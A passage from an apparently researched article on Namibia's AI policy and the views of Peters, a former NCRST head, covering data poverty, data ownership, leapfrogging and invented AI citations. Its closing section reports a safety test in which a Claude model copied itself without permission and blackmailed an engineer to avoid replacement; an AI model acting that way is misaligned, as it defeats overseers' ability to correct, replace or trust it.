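The NCRST's role differs from the task force's plan, in which the institute would report to the Office of the Prime Minister and the NCRST would only support it. The NCRST has helped carry out the assessment, begun the national strategy, funded research and opened the institute. Giving one organisation all this work could reduce the confusion over mandates, but it also makes independent review more important, because the NCRST would otherwise be judging whether its own recommendations had worked.

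The opening also does not show that the institute can do much research yet. In February the commission still listed computing power and high-quality datasets among the things Namibia needed to obtain.

### Did the assessment repeat the 2022 report?

Three days after the assessment's launch, Lameck Amugongo published the sharpest criticism of it. He is an AI specialist based in Europe who had taught at NUST and taken part in the 2023 meeting in Windhoek. In *AI is more than a readiness assessment report*, which appeared in The Brief and The Namibian, Amugongo (2025) argued that the assessment offered little new. He pointed out that an AI institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and ethical governance had been on Namibia's to-do list for three or four years. He wanted the country to build and test AI systems instead of writing more "shelf documents".

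He was mostly right about the repetition. Both reports recommended an AI institute, a national strategy, a body to coordinate policy, education reform, and better data and infrastructure. The assessment went further on ethics and law, with advice on testing critical systems, protecting human rights and making AI developers accountable. UNESCO had designed the assessment to cover these subjects.

The institute opened 13 months later, which suggests that the assessment did not go unused. This does not prove that the assessment was necessary, since the government could have acted on the 2022 recommendation without it. Both reports also called for the strategy and the data protection law, which support Amugongo's complaint better.

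He also wanted the government to fund rural schools with the "millions" that such reports cost. He suggested providing electricity and computer labs to 14 schools a year, so that 70 would be ready for AI after five years. However, Japan financed the pilot project, so Namibia might not have been able to spend that money on something else.

A recent project gives a rough idea of what Amugongo's plan might cost. The week the institute opened, the company YYeni AI handed over two AI tutoring labs to a secondary school in the coastal town of Lüderitz, where learners take tests, get immediate feedback and practise what they got wrong. The energy company BW Kudu and the Namibian Ports Authority contributed N$1.15 million, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026). At that price, 14 schools would cost about N$16 million a year, more than a third of the NCRST's government grant, and many rural schools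 would also need electricity. The Lüderitz school is the first of a planned 120, so something like his proposal is happening, but companies and a port authority are paying for it.

His criticism of the universities is harder to answer. He wrote that Namibia contributed almost nothing to the world's AI research, and that an AI degree meant little if the lecturers lacked practical expertise. NUST offers bachelor's and honours degrees in AI, according to Gaiseb's *NUST now offers AI courses*, and the central bank has funded an AI and robotics centre there. The degrees and the centre will produce graduates, but they do not show that the teaching is good or that research has increased. Amugongo supported a national institute only if its leader had real technical expertise and a record of AI research. The choice of director and the institute's first publications would be a fair test of that condition.

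He also argued that Namibia should separate AI policy from older technology policy such as data protection, noting that the United States leads in AI without a single federal data protection law. The two subjects do need different expertise, but the assessment had asked for both AI-specific rules and a data protection law, and the American example does not show that Namibia can do without either. A hospital that used patients' records to build a diagnostic tool would need rules on who may use the records, and separate rules on how accurate the tool must be before doctors rely on it.

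## Her public arguments about AI, data and Africa

Peters set out her views on AI most fully in a speech in September 2024 and a newspaper interview in August 2025, while she was head of the NCRST. In both she argued that Namibia needs AI systems of its own and that people must stay in charge of them. Her recorded remarks on elections, green hydrogen and digital literacy are much shorter.

### Data poverty

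On 9 September 2024 Peters told the eighth National ICT Summit in Windhoek that AI could speed up many of Namibia's development plans, according to NAMPA's *AI has the potential to revolutionise various sectors* (2024). She said that "data poverty", a lack of usable local data for building AI, was holding back Namibian solutions. She also said the country relied too heavily on AI and research from abroad, as van der Walt reported in *Africa's voice does not echo in AI*. Peters warned that AI could widen the digital divide and leave out African languages, value systems and indigenous knowledge.

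Peters knows the researchers in her field in Namibia, so she can tell when an AI system's answer omits their work. She gave this example in the August 2025 interview, which van der Walt published as *Can AI replace human intelligence?*

Most users could not tell that a chatbot's answer left out local research. If an official asks who has studied drought-resistant crops in northern Namibia, and the local studies exist only on paper, the chatbot has no record of them and may recommend foreign research on different soils. The official may then hire a foreign consultant when a suitable expert works in the same city. That expert loses the chance to do more research, so local data stay scarce.

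Peters also said that some AI systems leave out data that are already available. A bigger Namibian archive would not fix that. She said even a model trained on Namibian data might miss cultural nuance because developers "unknowingly" embed their own norms. GenderMag, the software evaluation method she worked on as an HCI researcher, starts from a similar concern that developers fail to imagine some users.

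She proposed to train unemployed young people to curate and clean data, "scrape all the data we can find on Namibia" into a repository, and then build up a group of local developers. The training is probably the most practical part, since people can learn to transcribe, label and check records fairly quickly. Scraping would add less, because it collects only what is already online, where foreign AI companies can collect it too. The material she described as "lying in someone's drawer" is more valuable, but somebody would have to find and digitise it.

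### Who should own the data

Other African specialists have said more about ownership. Lilian Wanzare and Melissa Omino discussed African language data at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. According to Digital Watch's *New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, one concern there was CC0, a legal tool for waiving rights to a dataset so that anyone can use it. A foreign company could then build a product from the data and owe nothing to the people whose language it used. Wanzare wanted licences that allow sharing but also return some of the benefits. Omino argued that communities should own their data, a stronger demand than consent.

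Peters's repository would raise the same question. If the NCRST collected recordings of elders explaining medicinal plants, Omino's approach would give the elders' community control over who could use the recordings. Peters wants AI to include indigenous knowledge, but in the interview she did not say who would own the repository or whether people could refuse to be included. Namibia still has no data protection law to settle this. Open access could also defeat part of her purpose, because large foreign companies are better equipped than Namibian start-ups to exploit free data.

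Lacina Koné, who leads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, is closer to Peters. Both think it matters who builds a system, as well as what data it contains. At the same forum, Koné said AI could be an "equalizer" for people who speak only one of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, according to IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). But he worried about systems that learn those languages and are "not trained by us".

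### Leapfrogging

At the ICT summit, Peters also said that Namibia could leapfrog, or adopt newer technology without going through the older stages. The usual example is the spread of mobile phones in African countries that had few landlines. She based her optimism on Namibia's young population and start-ups.

Four days later, The Brief's *Namibia’s AI progress hindered by skills shortage, infrastructure deficits, regulatory gaps* (2024) quoted her on both the country's strengths and its shortages:

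| | Strengths she named | Shortages she named |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% of the population under 35 | Specialised AI skills; up-to-date education |
| Networks and power | Extensive mobile networks; progress towards 5G | Better telecommunications; energy, and water for cooling |
| Computing | Underused high-performance computing centres at two universities | Data centres |
| Money and data | Potential for start-ups | Funding; local data |

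The shortages weaken the case for leapfrogging more than she acknowledged. Mobile phones let countries skip landlines because one mast could replace thousands of copper lines. AI increases the need for power stations, data centres and schools instead of replacing them. The task force she chaired had said much the same in 2022, when nearly half the population had no electricity.

Leapfrogging is more plausible for using AI than for building it, since anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot. Peters and colleagues put 3G coverage in Namibia at 92.7 per cent but internet users at only 64.4 per cent of the population. Many people within reach of a signal are therefore offline, and more masts alone would not help them. A lack of digital skills may be one reason. The columnist Sheehama reports in *The 4th Industrial Revolution in Namibia* that Peters was already concerned about digital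 literacy in 2023, despite growing career opportunities in AI.

Her two aims also conflict. The fastest way for Namibia to leapfrog is to adopt foreign AI products, which would deepen the dependence she complained about. One compromise would be to use Namibian data to adapt a foreign model that anyone can download. This needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and the universities' idle machines might be enough for small projects.

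If those machines were idle in 2024, a lack of computers was probably not Namibia's main constraint. Skilled people and good data may have been scarcer. But in 2026 Peters and colleagues listed "securing computing infrastructure" as a next step, so the existing centres may not suit larger AI projects.

Private companies are building computing capacity elsewhere in Africa. The businessman Strive Masiyiwa expects the continent's computing power to come from entrepreneurs, and UNDP's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* lists Cassava data centres in five countries, not including Namibia. The Namibia University of Science and Technology plans its own solar-powered AI research cluster, which would use lenses to focus sunlight on highly efficient solar cells. If it works, it would be a case of leapfrogging, because the cluster would depend less on the national grid. allAfrica's *Powering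 Africa's First Solar Ai Research Hub* described the university as still in "advanced discussions" with its partners.

Peters said that AI "doesn't require degrees but skills" and proposed boot camps for unemployed young people. A boot camp can teach someone to clean data or use AI tools at work, but it is unlikely to produce researchers who can design new models. Amugongo, who criticized the readiness assessment, wanted much deeper technical expertise. Peters also wanted a national AI institute for hands-on training, which Whitehead reports opened in September 2026.

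She saw green hydrogen as one of the industries that could benefit from AI. In early September 2024, she spoke at the Global African Green Hydrogen Summit about innovations that could help clean hydrogen spread, with a focus on AI, Future Media News reported. She told The Brief that AI could also help with critical minerals. She did not explain in her published remarks what AI would do in a hydrogen plant, though one plausible use is forecasting wind and sunshine to decide when to run the equipment. In a 2022 Windhoek Express profile, *Leader in information technology*, she said that hydrogen and related technologies should spread wealth through new opportunities and skills.

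### The AI strategy that did not exist

Peters's most concrete warning is about AI "hallucinations", false statements that an AI system presents as fact. In the August 2025 interview, she said an AI had invented a Namibian national AI strategy, which people praised and somebody put into a politician's speech. Later someone followed the links the AI had given as sources, and "they led to nowhere".

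In February 2025, IT News Africa (2025) described a new national strategy for Namibia, misspelled "Nambia", with a National AI Council and technical working groups. The Kenyan technology law centre CIPIT analysed the strategy in *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*, relying on that article for nearly all the details. CIPIT acknowledged that the strategy was "yet to be published publicly" but still called it a "bold step" and praised its decentralised structure. It later rewrote the post around the readiness assessment and removed the strategy. A year after the supposed launch, Peters and colleagues wrote that Namibia had no national AI strategy.

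It is less certain that an AI was to blame. IT News Africa credited its article to a staff writer, who may have used AI or simply made a mistake. Neighbouring Zambia did have a strategy, which the OECD lists as the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026). A writer who misspelled Namibia as "Nambia" could have confused the two countries. Whatever the cause, the episode supports her point that "nobody questioned it", because a research centre repeated the claim without seeing the document.

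In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy because its reference list contained sources that did not exist. According to *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (Schutters, 2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them. One invented article, supposedly in a real European law journal, helped to justify the draft's rules for high-risk AI. This is close to the failure Peters had described eight months earlier, but more serious because it reached an official government document.

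Peters also commented on AI and elections in February 2024. Kadhila (2024) introduced Peters's comments in *Tech companies join forces against AI election manipulation* by describing a pledge by technology companies to detect harmful AI content, but the written item does not include her argument. The pledge was probably the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, which 27 companies signed.

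Namibia held its own national elections that November. The Namibian think tank IPPR (2025) concluded that the country had been lucky that deepfakes were not a problem, although cruder AI-made fakes appeared throughout the year. It warned that deepfakes could become a serious issue later. TRT Afrika's *Namibia flags deepfake video of president promoting investment scheme* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the government had to disown an AI-generated video of President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah promoting an investment scheme. The video looks more like a scam than political manipulation.

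### AI as a mirror without instinct

In the same 2025 interview, Peters compared AI to a mirror. She said that people create the data AI learns from, so its stereotypes come from what they have made available about themselves. But she also thought AI was becoming something different, because it forms new associations of its own. A mirror cannot do that, so the comparison is more useful for explaining where AI's biases come from than for predicting what AI will do. Peters gave these new associations as her reason for wanting guardrails "not just for the creators, but for AI itself".

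She believed AI would never have instinct, which she considered part of intelligence. She gave the example of a war, where she thought an AI with "the goal of killing" would not try to rescue children, but a human soldier would have the instinct to save them.

Whether AI has instinct depends heavily on the definition. If instinct means an inborn drive that evolved in living things, then AI lacks it, however capable it becomes. But that does not tell us how an AI would behave in her example. The main problem there is that someone told the machine to kill without also telling it to protect children. Human instinct is not a reliable safeguard either, because soldiers have often killed children. Her example is a good argument against giving weapons such a narrow goal, but it does not prove that only a being with instinct could behave better.

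Peters also said, "If you want to make AI autonomous, it will not work." If she meant that AI cannot work effectively on its own, that claim is out of date. By late 2026, despite lacking instinct, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics.

She may have meant instead that autonomous AI would turn out badly, which would fit the rest of the interview better. That could be true even if AI is capable, because the more an AI can do by itself, the more damage it can cause when its goals are wrong.

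### Guardrails and human control

Peters named one guardrail in the interview: "Critical decisions must be taken by a human." She said AI should remain a tool. At the 2024 summit she had also called for sound legislation and said that "human control must remain paramount". She did not define a critical decision. A missile strike clearly qualifies, but a rule would have to cover less clear cases, such as a hospital deciding which patient to treat first or a bank refusing a loan.

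Her guardrail also depends on people using their own judgement. An official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may start signing them without reading them. Peters mentioned a related concern, that AI is "dumbing us down" as people rely on it more. She did not think avoiding AI was realistic, since nearly every platform now includes it.

Kehad Snydewel called for an "African Artificial Intelligence" in a July 2025 article for Future Media News. He also wanted human guidance, but his headline added "for now". Peters gave no date or level of AI ability at which human control could end.

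She was worried about AI systems that act against the people who run them. She asked whether hallucinations and unexpected abilities could lead to "rogue behaviours", and cited reports that a Claude model, made by the US company Anthropic, had copied itself without permission and blackmailed an engineer. The interview presents these as events in a business setting, but the blackmail took place in a safety test with a fictional company and engineer. The test is still evidence that a model can choose a harmful way to avoid replacement.

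Peters has spoken about AI escaping human control in particular situations. In her reported speeches and interviews, she has not discussed a permanent loss of control or the risk of human extinction, but this does not show what she thinks about either.
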